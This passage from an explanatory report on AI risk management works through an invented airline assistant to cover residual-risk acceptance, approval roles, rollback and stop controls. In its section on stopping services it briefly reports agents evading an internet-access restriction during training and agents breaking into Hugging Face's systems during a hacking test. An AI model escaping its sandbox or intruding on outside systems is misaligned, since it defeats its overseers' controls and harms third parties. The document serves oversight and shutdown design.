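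Safeguards for language models can fail together for several reasons. The filter and the second check may use the same model and pass the same plausible but false deadline. Both may time out when the servers are overloaded, or read the same outdated policy page. Without evidence of independence, the only safe assumption is that the pair is no better than its better member. Srivastava asks for a test with both safeguards degraded before anyone assumes the pair is better than that. The airline can also run both on the same wrong promises and count how many get past the pair. To support the 0.25% figure directly, it needs to test 1,197 wrong promises and have none get through.

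### Reduced, insured or accepted

Insurance, a clause in the supplier's contract or a manager's signature can settle who pays for the airline's wrong answers, but they don't reduce the number of wrong answers, which may still be 31. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) therefore uses "risk mitigation" only for measures that make harm less likely or less severe, not for transferring or accepting risk.

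The statement should have separate entries for what reduces harm and for who pays for it. Compensation can belong in both. If the airline finds wrong answers itself and repays passengers within a week, it reduces their loss, but it has to show that it finds these errors. A promise to compensate anyone who complains doesn't help passengers who never learn that the answer was wrong.

### Risks without data

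For some events, the airline has no tests or past cases. For example, it may not know how a passenger in acute distress reacts to a fluent, cheerful machine. Writing "unlikely" would be a guess, so the entry can instead read "likelihood unknown, no tests and no past cases", followed by the worst plausible outcome, the number of people exposed, the first sign that staff would notice, and a deadline for someone to look for data. The person who signs then knows they are accepting a risk whose likelihood is unknown rather than low.

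Failures that nobody has thought of are harder to record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% on this point because the framework had no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release.

Statistics can help a little. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be a new species, using the number of species seen exactly once. If 300 test conversations contain six kinds of failure that appeared once each, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 6 in 300, or 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that testers may check after every trial, stopping once it is low enough. The formula for clean trials does not allow this because it assumes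 that the number of trials is fixed in advance.

Li and colleagues tried the method on real sessions with coding agents, after an AI judge had sorted the agents' failures into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than one new session in ten would contain an unseen kind of failure. At the airline, that limit would still allow up to 200 conversations with an unseen kind of failure on the first day. The result also depends on how finely the testers divide failures into kinds, and the method gives a spelling mistake the same weight as a catastrophe.

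### Can anyone quantify rare, severe harm?

Errors such as a wrong fare happen often enough to be counted. Developers of the most capable models also have to consider whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, and researchers disagree about whether such risks can be quantified at all.

Kaur and Li and colleagues agree more about the limits of testing. Kaur calculates that for harms rarer than about 14 in a million, even 100,000 trials without harm cannot halve the odds that a model is twice as dangerous as it should be. Li and colleagues concede that sampling cannot put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. They disagree about whether risk models and expert judgment can supply the estimate that testing cannot.

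*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that AI risks can be quantified and sets out six steps for doing so. Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach of this kind, in which analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, estimate how likely each event is without AI, use test results to estimate what AI changes, and combine the estimates. The main argument for numbers is that they expose disagreement. If one expert puts the probability of a step in an attack at 1% and another puts it at 30%, they can argue about that step, whereas both might have called the whole risk "moderate".

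*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks with a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. Critics say that such studies do not scale, so the paper also experiments with using language models to simulate the experts. It cites nuclear power and aviation, which moved from verbal ratings to numbers over time. However, those industries could draw on long records of component failures.

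*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many possible harms from advanced AI have neither happened nor been seriously imagined, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the outcomes. It still recommends combining qualitative and quantitative work, so it objects only to relying on numbers alone. Feakins and colleagues doubt that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will cope with such unpredictable systems. If a catastrophe counts as infinitely severe, they note, any probability above zero makes the risk infinite, and the calculation can no longer distinguish a careful release from a reckless one. They point instead to the British rule of reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

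Ziosi and colleagues add that a score can seem more precise than it is, that harms such as discrimination are hard to measure, and that there is no relevant history of losing control of an AI system to draw on. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows verbal ratings, risk matrices and probability distributions.

Numerical risk estimates are useful for comparing safeguards, even when every figure is rough. If they show that most attack scenarios depend on one step, the developer knows where to put its effort. But a total over the scenarios people have imagined leaves out all the others, so it cannot fill the "at most" field of a residual-risk statement. For a rare, severe harm, the team should attach the estimate with its range and the experts' disagreements, and write in the "at most" field that the team has no upper bound.

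## Who may accept the remaining risk, and until when

Someone at the airline must now decide whether up to 31 wrong answers about bereavement fares in thirty days are tolerable. If each cost a passenger the full £400, the airline would owe £12,400. The head of digital services would accept that risk today because the launch is her project, while the company lawyer would prefer that nobody signed. If the wrong person signs, everyone else will believe that someone has weighed the risk, even if nobody has.

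### What makes an acceptance valid

An acceptance is worth relying on if it meets five conditions.

1. **Authority over the service and its budget.** The risk acceptor can take the assistant offline and can pay for refunds, corrections and extra staff. Someone who can do neither is accepting a risk that other people will have to deal with.
2. **Knowledge of the stated risk.** The acceptor has read the statement of what remains, including what the team doesn't know, and can explain it without the team's help.
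3. **Separation from those who built and tested the service.** A developer who signs is marking her own work, and a tester who signs has a reason to find his own tests convincing.
4. **Freedom to refuse.** If the advertising is booked and the acceptor's bonus depends on the launch date, the signature says little about the risk. It helps to ask when this person last refused or restricted a release.
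5. **A written record.** It names the person, the version, the risk, the conditions, the expiry date and the events that end the acceptance early.

The first and third conditions conflict, because whoever controls the budget usually wants the launch. Taking the budget away creates the opposite bias. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of software approval in the US military, describes officials who answer for security breaches but have no budget and no responsibility for delays. Their safe course is to refuse or ask for more documents. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while software fixes waited for approval. That is one person's account, and Carroll found no consistent government data on how long approvals take, but the officials' incentive is easy to recognise.

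The airline therefore needs someone who bears both costs. The director of customer operations is a reasonable choice if her budget covers the call centre, whose workload the assistant reduces, as well as refunds and complaints. She did not build the assistant, and she can ask internal audit to check the tests.

### Owning, advising, approving a change and accepting

Organisations often have a signature on file from someone who was deciding something else.

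| Role | At the airline | What this person decides | What the signature does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Head of digital services | What the assistant should do and which release to propose | The risk of her own proposal |
| Adviser | Lawyer, privacy officer, tester | What the law requires or the evidence supports | Permission to launch |
| Change approver | Manager of the change calendar | Whether release 14 can be installed tonight without disrupting other systems | Whether 31 wrong answers are tolerable |
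| Risk acceptor | Director of customer operations | Whether the service may run with the stated risk | Any change to the test results or the threshold |

People can easily overstate an adviser's role afterwards. "Legal reviewed it" may mean that a lawyer read the terms of use and never saw the error rate. An adviser who can only comment is also a weak safeguard. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, describes a stronger kind of advice called "effective challenge". The reviewers have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. At the airline, a tester with that standing could insist that the director see a failed run before she signs.

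Long approval chains make it less clear who has accepted which risks. At CMS, the agency that runs the US health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, six parties review the file on a new system before it goes to the head of information security and then to the chief information officer, who alone accepts the risk. The others can improve the file, but each may assume that somebody else read it closely.

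A board can discuss a release and vote on it, but members who vote with the majority rarely feel personally responsible. The airline can keep the board's discussion and still record the name of one person who accepts the remaining risk. If two people share the authority, as happens when a service spans two departments, they should write down beforehand what each is responsible for and what happens if they disagree.

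### The US authorisation to operate

The authorisation to operate is the most detailed version of these ideas. Under NIST's 2018 risk management framework, it has four steps.

1. The owner of the system assembles a file with the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a dated list of weaknesses still to be fixed.
2. A senior manager called the authorising official, or a representative, determines the risk together with the agency's security officer and, if personal data are involved, its privacy officer.
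3. They choose a response to each risk. If they decide to fix a weakness, assessors test it again and add the new finding without altering the old one. If they accept it, the weakness stays in the assessment report and staff watch for changes that would make it worse.
4. The authorising official consults whoever oversees risk for the whole organisation, and then grants or refuses the authorisation.

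Under NIST's model, authorising officials typically control the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. The practice Carroll criticises departs from this model because its military officials do neither.

The authorising official can delegate almost all of the work, but not the decision itself or the signature on it. A representative may coordinate the work, analyse the risk and negotiate with the system's owner. In federal agencies the official must also be a government employee, so a contractor may assess a system but may not accept its risk. The airline can copy this rule, but it then needs someone who can decide when the director is on holiday. A second director can do this if he has his own authority to accept the risk and has read the same statement, but a deputy signing in the director's name would defeat the purpose of the rule.

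The official's decision document states the conditions, the termination date and any events that trigger a review. The system's owner must acknowledge and comply with the conditions, and the official must keep checking that they do. If the owner breaks the conditions, the official can rescind the authorisation. When an official refuses to authorise a system that is already running, NIST requires all activity to stop.

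At CMS an authorisation usually lasts three years, with penetration tests, control assessments and a recertification every year. A major change, such as a software upgrade or a new kind of data, requires a new assessment and authorisation before then. This exception matters a lot for AI, because about 18 new Opus models would appear in three years if Anthropic kept releasing them at the pace it did between May and September 2026.

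#### Authorisation without an end date

NIST also allows "ongoing authorisation", in which regular reviews replace the termination date. The system must first pass a complete initial review, and the organisation must have a programme that monitors its safeguards at set intervals. The official then signs a new decision to show that the termination date no longer applies. At each review, and whenever a trigger event occurs, the official uses current information to decide again whether the risk is acceptable.

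This can be stricter than a three-year authorisation, because nobody waits three years to review the risk. It can also be much weaker, because NIST lets each organisation choose how formally the official confirms a renewed acceptance. In a careless organisation, the official might confirm it by clicking on a dashboard that nobody has read.

NIST considers the approach impractical unless software does a substantial part of the monitoring. That suits ordinary security controls, since a program can check every hour whether a server has the latest patch. But no program can reliably check whether the airline's assistant gave a grieving passenger the right fare. The airline should keep the end date until it has people who check enough real answers.

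#### Relying on somebody else's authorisation

When an agency wants to use a system that another agency has already authorised, NIST's "authorisation to use" lets it rely on the existing file instead of repeating all the work. The agency's own official must still review that file, considering how old the results are and whether the system will run in a different environment. The agency may ask for more safeguards or add its own. Its official then signs and takes the same responsibility as if the agency had built the system.

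The airline is in a similar position with the supplier of its model, because the supplier accepted only its own risk when it decided to release the model.

### What has changed in US defence

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases and ten principles, including automation and continuous monitoring. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* presents it as a replacement for the old framework. It is harder to establish what has changed in practice. Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon had yet to release its update of the framework. In August, Carroll judged the construct too new to assess and still relied on a 2022 Pentagon instruction for people's roles. NIST lists no successor to its own 2018 framework.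 It would be premature to assume that the role of authorising official has been abolished.

An earlier reform let the official accept a development process instead of each version of the software. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained this kind of authorisation in 2018, so its developers could release checked updates without asking again. The Pentagon set department-wide criteria for these authorisations in 2024. For an AI service, such an authorisation is only as good as the checks in the process. If they cover known code vulnerabilities but not the assistant's answers about bereavement fares, the official has accepted new versions whose answers nobody has tested.

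Carroll also describes "authorizing official shopping". No central directory shows which official covers which kind of system, so teams rely on personal contacts and have an incentive to look for the official who asks for the least. The same can happen in a company with several directors. The remedy is to decide in a written policy who accepts which risks, before any team has a release to propose.

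Congress has tried to correct the bias towards delay. According to Carroll, the defence act for 2026 sets deadlines, creates an appeal procedure and requires a written justification when an authorisation is late. She considers it the only reform so far that changes what officials have to answer for. It could also push some of them to approve files they have not understood to avoid having to justify a delay.

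### Other ways to allocate the decision

**Higher risks need approval from more senior officials.** MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's safety standard for equipment such as aircraft and weapons, sorts hazards into four risk levels by severity and probability. Under the acquisition rules it refers to, a programme manager may accept only low and medium risks. A serious risk goes to the executive above the programme manager, and a high risk goes to the top acquisition official of the military service concerned.

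Because the rating determines who decides, a team that wants to avoid senior review can argue for rating a hazard "medium" instead of "serious". Somebody outside the team should therefore confirm the rating. Ten medium risks can also add up to a serious one without any senior manager reviewing them, so the airline could set a limit on the total. If the director may accept expected losses of up to £20,000 a month, a second assistant with the same £12,400 exposure would bring the total to £24,800, and the decision would have to go to the chief executive.

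The UK Government's reference operating model makes the senior responsible owner accountable for re-certification and, in its table of responsibilities, for going live. The seniority required rises with the tier. A product owner is enough at the lowest tier, while the highest involves a board and requires that a minister be informed. Critical services need re-certification every quarter. The model is inconsistent about whether the tier below does too, because its description of the tiers limits the quarterly cycle to critical services, but its list of evidence for live services applies it to both tiers.

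The model also limits what the owner may accept by setting a minimum accuracy for each tier. A department may not go below it without the consent of a strategic board. In the third tier, which includes advice to citizens that has real consequences, the minimum is 92%. The airline's threshold of one wrong answer in ten allows 90% accuracy, so a civil servant running a similar service could not accept it alone. These minimums protect the owner as well as the public, because nobody can press her to accept a risk beyond her authority.

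**Waivers with a duty to stop.** In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI. These are uses where the AI's output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system for that purpose unless its chief AI officer waives the practice for that particular system. Those who want to continue therefore have to justify it, because a waiver requires a written finding that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and reassess them if conditions change significantly.

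Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and overall. It does not specify who makes that judgment. A provider could satisfy the wording with a committee minute, so it should voluntarily name the person who accepts the risk. Under a July 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

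The bank guidance SR 26-2, dated 17 April 2026, asks banks to define who is responsible at each stage of a model's life, but it does not say who may accept the remaining risk. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are new and changing fast. For these systems, banks have to rely on their general risk management. Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk* reports that the regulators have promised a request for information on AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned in July.

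Even for older kinds of model, the guidance is not enforceable. The regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also suggests an approach to urgent cases that is useful for any gate. A bank that urgently needs to use a model before anyone has validated it should tell those affected about the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

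### Who decides at the AI companies

Developers of the most capable models also have to decide who accepts the remaining risk, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) is unusually direct about this. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which explicitly includes accepting the remaining risk. The board can review and reverse that decision.

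Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether to accept the remaining risk. Internal and external experts advised them, and the two informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left the general release of a model with dangerous capabilities to an appropriate corporate governance body, which it did not name.

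A chief executive has the authority, the budget and usually the knowledge to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, but is not independent, since nobody in the company has more to gain from the launch. An advisory group can correct for this only if it can take disagreements to the board and the company records each time the chief executive overrules it.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if one developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. But a competitor's progress does not make Anthropic's own model any safer. Anyone who accepts a risk for this reason should record the full risk and give competition as the reason for accepting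 it. Otherwise, a later reader could mistake a strategic judgment for a finding about safety.

### Expiry by date and by event

The director's acceptance for release 14 could be quite short:

> From 2 November to 1 December 2026, I accept the stated risk that release 14 will give wrong answers about bereavement fares. Staff will check every answer about these fares within two working days and repay passengers who lost money because of a wrong one. This acceptance ends early if staff confirm more than six wrong answers in any seven days, if the model, prompt or reply filter changes, or if I leave this post.

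The limit of six allows for a little random variation, because the airline would expect about four wrong answers a week at the measured error rate of 3%.

Organisations easily overlook the departure of the person who signed, which NIST lists among the events that can trigger a review. The new official reads the current file and, if the risk is acceptable, signs for it personally. If it isn't, they may impose new conditions on the existing authorisation but may not extend its end date. Under the UK model, failure to complete a handover within ten working days of a change of senior responsible owner is a reason to pause the service.

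A trigger also has to be specific enough for an engineer to recognise easily. NIST defines a "significant change" as one likely to substantively affect security or privacy. Carroll finds this too imprecise in practice. In her hypothetical case, a manager with urgent updates can either install them without approval or leave users without the fixes for months. The airline's list of three components is cruder but leaves less room for disagreement.

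#### Renewal

To renew the acceptance, the team should bring evidence gathered since the last decision. Suppose that by 22 November, three weeks after launch, staff have checked all 420 answers about bereavement fares and found 10 wrong. The measured error rate is 2.4%, and the one-sided upper limit is about 4.0%. The director would now be accepting up to 24 wrong answers in the next thirty days instead of 31, based on real passengers' questions. If release 15 replaces release 14, she also needs a reason to believe that these results apply to the new release.

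The absence of complaints is poor evidence, since misinformed passengers may never find out.

#### When an acceptance lapses

If nobody has signed by midnight on 1 December, the assistant would keep running in many companies, because somebody has to act to switch it off. An expiry date has little effect unless the deployment system checks it and switches the service to a state that somebody has already approved. For the airline, that could mean showing the policy page without an answer from the model and passing questions to staff.

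Shutting a system down when its risk acceptance expires can also cause harm. A hospital that loses its triage assistant overnight may take longer to treat patients, and an airline's call centre may be overwhelmed if this happens during a snowstorm. The organisation should therefore choose a fallback when it accepts the risk. It can also allow one extension, of days rather than months, but only someone senior to the person who accepted the risk may grant it. They must sign before the deadline, because a late signature is not evidence that anyone was weighing the risk in the meantime.

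#### Exceptions that renew themselves

The more common failure is renewing an exception without thinking about it. For example, a team asks to run without the reply filter for thirty days because the filter is too slow. The reason is good, so the director agrees. A month later no problems have come to light, so she agrees again. By the sixth renewal, the team cites the previous five in its request, the engineer who understood the filter has left, and running without the filter has become normal.

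Workload makes this worse. Carroll reports that a US military official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. She says continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014 but rarely happens, and that officials return to a system when its authorisation runs out. An official with 300 systems on three-year terms must make about two decisions a week. With thirty-day terms, that would rise to ten a day, and hardly anyone could read ten files a day carefully. Short terms help only if the organisation has enough people authorised to accept risk, or reserves those terms for its riskiest services.

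Signs that nobody reviewed a renewal include wording that is identical from month to month, a newest test that is older than the last renewal, and twenty acceptances with the same date and time. The airline can make unreviewed renewals harder by letting an exception lapse unless somebody submits new evidence, and by sending each further renewal one level higher. A chief executive who sees a filter exception for the third time is likely to ask why the airline hasn't bought a faster filter.

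### Risk to people who never agreed

The director signs to accept the remaining risk, but passengers bear most of it. A passenger who asks the assistant about flying to a funeral has never seen the figure of 31 wrong answers and had no say in the decision. It is fair to ask how the director can accept the risk on their behalf.

Agreeing to the terms of use does little to show that passengers accepted the risk, because few of them read the terms, which are unlikely to mention an error rate. A notice beside the chat window is better, provided that it offers a real alternative, such as a telephone line that somebody answers. But only people who use the service can consent, and its errors can also affect people who never use it, such as a brother waiting at a funeral for someone who didn't travel.

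Another reply is that passengers also benefit from the assistant. It answers at three in the morning, and call-centre staff make mistakes too. If staff gave wrong answers 6% of the time, an assistant whose error rate was at most 5.2% would not add to the risk passengers already face. This argument is strong when the airline has measured both rates on the same questions, but many companies have measured neither. It is also stronger for passengers as a group than for each individual. If the assistant does well with native English speakers and badly with people who write English as a second language, the second group bears added risk for the first group's convenience.

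People also impose risks on strangers every day without asking, by driving or by flying aircraft over their houses. Society tolerates this because public rules limit the risk and make someone liable for the damage. NIST's authorising official accepts risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation, but does so as a public official under laws that an elected legislature passed. A company director has no such mandate. She can cite the law if it sets limits for her kind of service, but this justification is much weaker where the rules leave out generative AI or do not yet apply.

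Compensation answers part of the objection if the airline looks for its own mistakes. Under the UK model, the appeal process should be stronger when the stakes are higher, from a defined appeal in the third tier to a statutory appeal and an ombudsman in the highest. Neither compensation nor appeals help with losses that money cannot repair.

Those at risk could also take part in the decision. MIL-STD-882E requires a user representative to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Carroll points out that the military instructions on software approval give the people who operate the system no formal role, although they suffer when it fails or arrives late. The airline could give a passenger group the right to see the statement of remaining risk and refer it to the board. The group could not consent for every passenger, but it might raise a question that nobody inside the company had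 reason to ask.

Strictly speaking, the director can accept only the airline's own losses. Her decision also exposes passengers to a risk, and she owes them a justification. The record should therefore state who bears each risk, what they have been told, how they can avoid it, and what they will receive if the harm occurs.

These replies weaken as the possible harm grows. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the victims would include people who have never heard of the company, could not have opted out, and might not survive to claim compensation. The case for a decision-maker outside the company is strongest here. Opponents answer that public authorities are slow and often lack the technical knowledge, and Carroll's account of military approvals gives them some support. But her evidence is about delays in approving useful software, and it does not show that a developer's chief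 executive is entitled to accept a risk of mass death on behalf of everyone else.

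## Can operators restrict, roll back or stop the service

The director's acceptance of release 14 ends early if staff confirm more than six wrong answers about bereavement fares in any seven days. When they confirm the seventh, someone must be able to restrict the assistant or switch it off without taking down the rest of the airline's website. These stop controls must work whatever the model does, so the airline builds them into the servers, accounts and network around it. The airline can stop sending requests to its supplier's computers, although it can't switch them off.

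### From slowing down to switching off

| Control | What it ends | What keeps running | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Most of the traffic, and so most of the harm | Every function, including the faulty one, for fewer people | A limit in the software in front of the model; a message for people it turns away |
| Removing a tool or permission | One kind of action, such as refunds | Conversation and the other tools | A separate permission for each tool; a tested reply for when the tool is missing |
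| Disabling a feature or user group | Exposure to the faulty part | The service for everyone else | A switch for each feature and group, and a reliable way to recognise them |
| Returning to an earlier version | Faults that the new version introduced | Faults that both versions share | The complete earlier release, still installable and still authorised |
| Revoking credentials | Access to bookings, payments and other systems | The model's replies; jobs it has already handed to other systems | A separate account for the assistant; a list of every credential it holds |
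| Full halt | All new replies and actions | The effects of earlier ones | A switch outside the service; a fallback for users |

The best choice is usually the mildest control that is certain to end the harm. If only the answers about bereavement fares are wrong, the airline can send those questions to staff and let the system keep answering questions about baggage. Early in an incident, though, nobody may know what is wrong. Restricting the service broadly and relaxing the limits later is then safer than trying one small restriction after another while passengers keep getting wrong answers.

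Partial restrictions can cause new faults. If an assistant loses its refund tool but its prompt still describes the tool, it may keep telling passengers that their money is on its way. The team should test the assistant in each restricted state before launch.

Revoking the assistant's credentials can also stop it, but this needs preparation. If the assistant uses the same account as online check-in, revoking that account stops check-in too, and the engineer on duty will hesitate to do it. Some systems accept a login token until it expires, even after it has been revoked. With a one-hour token, revocation can therefore take up to an hour to work, unless the booking system checks on every request whether its token has been revoked.

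In September 2026 OpenAI restricted tool use by its most capable models. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause of "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

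The announcement did not cover OpenAI's less capable models, or the use of its strongest ones without tools. But "with tool-use" could apply to inference alone or to all three activities, and news reports described the measure only as a pause in training. An engineer who receives such an order needs a list of the jobs to stop, though the ambiguity may be harmless in a public statement.

### Why restoring the old model may not help

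Suppose the airline installs a new model on Monday and complaints rise on Tuesday. Restoring the old model may not help if other parts of the service also changed.

- **Prompt.** The team may have rewritten the prompt for the new model. The old model with the new prompt is a combination that nobody has tested.
- **Documents.** If somebody uploaded a wrong fare table on Monday, the old model will quote it too. If the team also rebuilt the search index with a different embedding model, the old search software may not work with it.
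- **Memory.** Suppose the assistant keeps notes about passengers, and the new model wrote "promised a 30% bereavement discount" in one of them. The old model will read that note and may treat the promise as valid. Open conversations cause the same problem, because the software sends the earlier messages along with each new one.
- **Surrounding code.** xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on code upstream of the model. Restoring an older model would have left that code in place.

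The team should therefore restore all the components listed in the earlier release's manifest together. Memory needs separate treatment because the notes written since Monday also contain information the airline wants to keep, such as a passenger's request for a wheelchair. If each note is labelled with the number of the release that wrote it, staff can set aside the suspect notes and review them.

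The earlier release also has to be usable. The supplier may have retired the model that release uses, or the release's authorisation may have expired the day before release 14 went live. The airline can avoid an emergency decision by keeping the earlier release authorised as a fallback for as long as the new one runs.

Data can also cause an outage when a company has released its code carefully. Google Cloud's report on its outage of 12 June 2025 describes a fault in Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to Google's cloud are authorized and within quota. Google added new code on 29 May and released it region by region without problems, because the faulty part ran only when a particular kind of policy data arrived. On 12 June somebody entered such data with blank fields. It spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed.

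Google had built an off switch for the new code. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25, and finished applying it within 40. Some of the larger regions took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, because so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded a shared database. Customers waited about an hour for the first notice on Google's status page, which the outage had also taken down. An AI service is exposed to the same kind of failure if it tests new code on a small group but sends new policy pages or prompt settings to everyone at once.

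### Stopping an agent halfway through a job

Stopping an agent that carries out tasks may leave work unfinished in several other systems, which is rarely a problem with an assistant that only answers questions. Suppose a later release of the airline's assistant can rebook passengers by cancelling the old seat, reserving a new one and charging the difference. If an engineer halts it after it cancels the old seat but before it reserves the new one, the passenger has no seat. If it repeats the whole job after a restart, it may charge the passenger twice.

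*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) discusses such failures in systems that manage computer networks. It proposes a durable record at the "commit point", where planning turns into action with outside consequences. The record contains the authorisation, the effect, and any duty to compensate if the job fails. If the system might retry the action, the record also includes an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. A payment system that receives the same key twice can recognise the duplicate and charge only once.

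The proposal is a design with a plan for testing it, and it covers crashes, outdated information and duplicated actions but excludes attacks. Its records would still give the airline what it needs to stop a rebooking agent in an orderly way:

1. Refuse new jobs.
2. Freeze the queue, including scheduled jobs and automatic retries. Otherwise a job that was waiting during the halt may run hours later, when nobody is watching.
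3. Give actions already under way a few seconds to finish, then revoke the agent's credentials and any it has passed to other agents.
4. List every action without a confirmed outcome, and check in the booking and payment systems what happened.
5. Complete or undo each one, for example by restoring the cancelled seat or returning a duplicate charge.
6. Review the frozen queue before anyone restarts the agent.

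If the agent is causing harm, the engineer should revoke its credentials first and deal with half-finished bookings afterwards. Some effects will remain either way. The airline can't unsend an email, and another passenger may already have bought the cancelled seat, so the plan also needs staff with the authority to find a replacement seat.

### What thirty minutes cost

Suppose a service answers 200 requests a minute and, after a bad update, 2% of its replies are harmful, which is four a minute. Monitoring takes 15 minutes to raise an alarm, the people on duty take 10 minutes to decide to halt the service, and the halt takes 5 minutes to take effect. In those 30 minutes, the service produces 120 harmful replies.

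Half of the 120 harmful replies came before anyone knew of the problem, and another 40 came while people were deciding what to do. The team can reduce the 40 without rushing the decision. If the engineer is allowed to cut traffic to a tenth as soon as the alarm sounds, and the cut works immediately, the remaining 15 minutes add 6 harmful replies instead of 60, bringing the total down to 66.

A canary release to 5% of traffic would handle 10 requests a minute and produce one harmful reply every five minutes, or 6 over the same 30 minutes instead of 120. This assumes that the team detects the problem as quickly as it would at full traffic, which depends on its detection method.

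Reviewers who can read 10 replies a minute detect the problem equally fast in the canary and the full service, because 2% of replies are harmful in both. In 15 minutes they read 150 replies and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. If the company relies on complaints instead, and it takes 60 harmful replies to produce enough of them to attract attention, the full service reaches 60 in 15 minutes, while the canary takes five hours. By the time the halt takes effect, the canary has produced 63 harmful replies in total, about ten times as many as planned.

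Detection can take much longer than this. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills (see OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and then moved to contain them. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, so ending one agent's session would have achieved little.

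Critics of emergency switches make a similar point in Arab48's news report *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026). They argue that some attacks by AI agents took months to discover, and that by then the break-ins were largely over. A faster switch can't stop an attack that has already finished, although it can prevent the next one. A company that discovers attacks this late gains more from earlier alarms. For instance, if a test is supposed to be isolated, any connection to an outside system can trigger a halt before anyone has worked out what the agents are doing.

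### How much of the harm a response prevents

Srivastava expresses the value of monitoring and response with three probabilities. The first, d, is the chance that the team detects a failure. Given detection, t is the chance that somebody acts in time, and given timely action, c is the chance that the action contains the failure. The probability that all three happen is d × t × c. Under certain assumptions, the share of the harm that remains is:

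1 − dtc

At the airline, staff check every answer about bereavement fares within two working days. Suppose they spot 90% of the wrong answers, reach 70% of the passengers who received those answers before they pay or cancel, and prevent the loss for 80% of the passengers they reach. Then dtc = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, and 49.6% of the harm remains. If all 31 wrong answers in the risk statement would otherwise have hurt someone, about 15 still would.

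The formula also helps the airline decide what to improve. Perfect detection would reduce the remaining harm to 44%, while reaching 90% of the passengers in time, with detection unchanged, would reduce it to about 35%. The airline should therefore spend its money on faster phone calls. If nobody acts in time, t is zero and detection prevents no harm, however accurate it is.

Srivastava's own example, also invented, uses ranges. With d between 0.7 and 0.9, and t and c each between 0.6 and 0.8, between 42.4% and 74.8% of the harm remains. Over 100,000 sessions, the response saves between 252 and 6,912 units of money. The range is wide mainly because the loss without monitoring is uncertain by a factor of twelve. Calculating the ranges of losses with and without monitoring separately, then subtracting one from the other, would give savings of −7,976 to 11,576. The negative values, which would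 mean that monitoring makes things worse, appear only because this calculation counts the same uncertainty twice.

The factor depends on five assumptions, each of which can fail at the airline:

- Monitoring changes neither how often failures happen nor how severe the resulting harm is. This fails if developers test less carefully because they expect staff to catch mistakes.
- A contained failure does no harm. A passenger who gets a corrected fare after a night of worry has still suffered some.
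- The failures that the team misses are no more harmful than the average. If staff spot absurd promises that nobody would believe and miss plausible wrong deadlines, the formula understates the remaining harm.
- The team measured all three probabilities on the same kinds of failure and under the same conditions as the harm, and the starting figure doesn't already include some detection or containment.
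- Containment comes before the harm.

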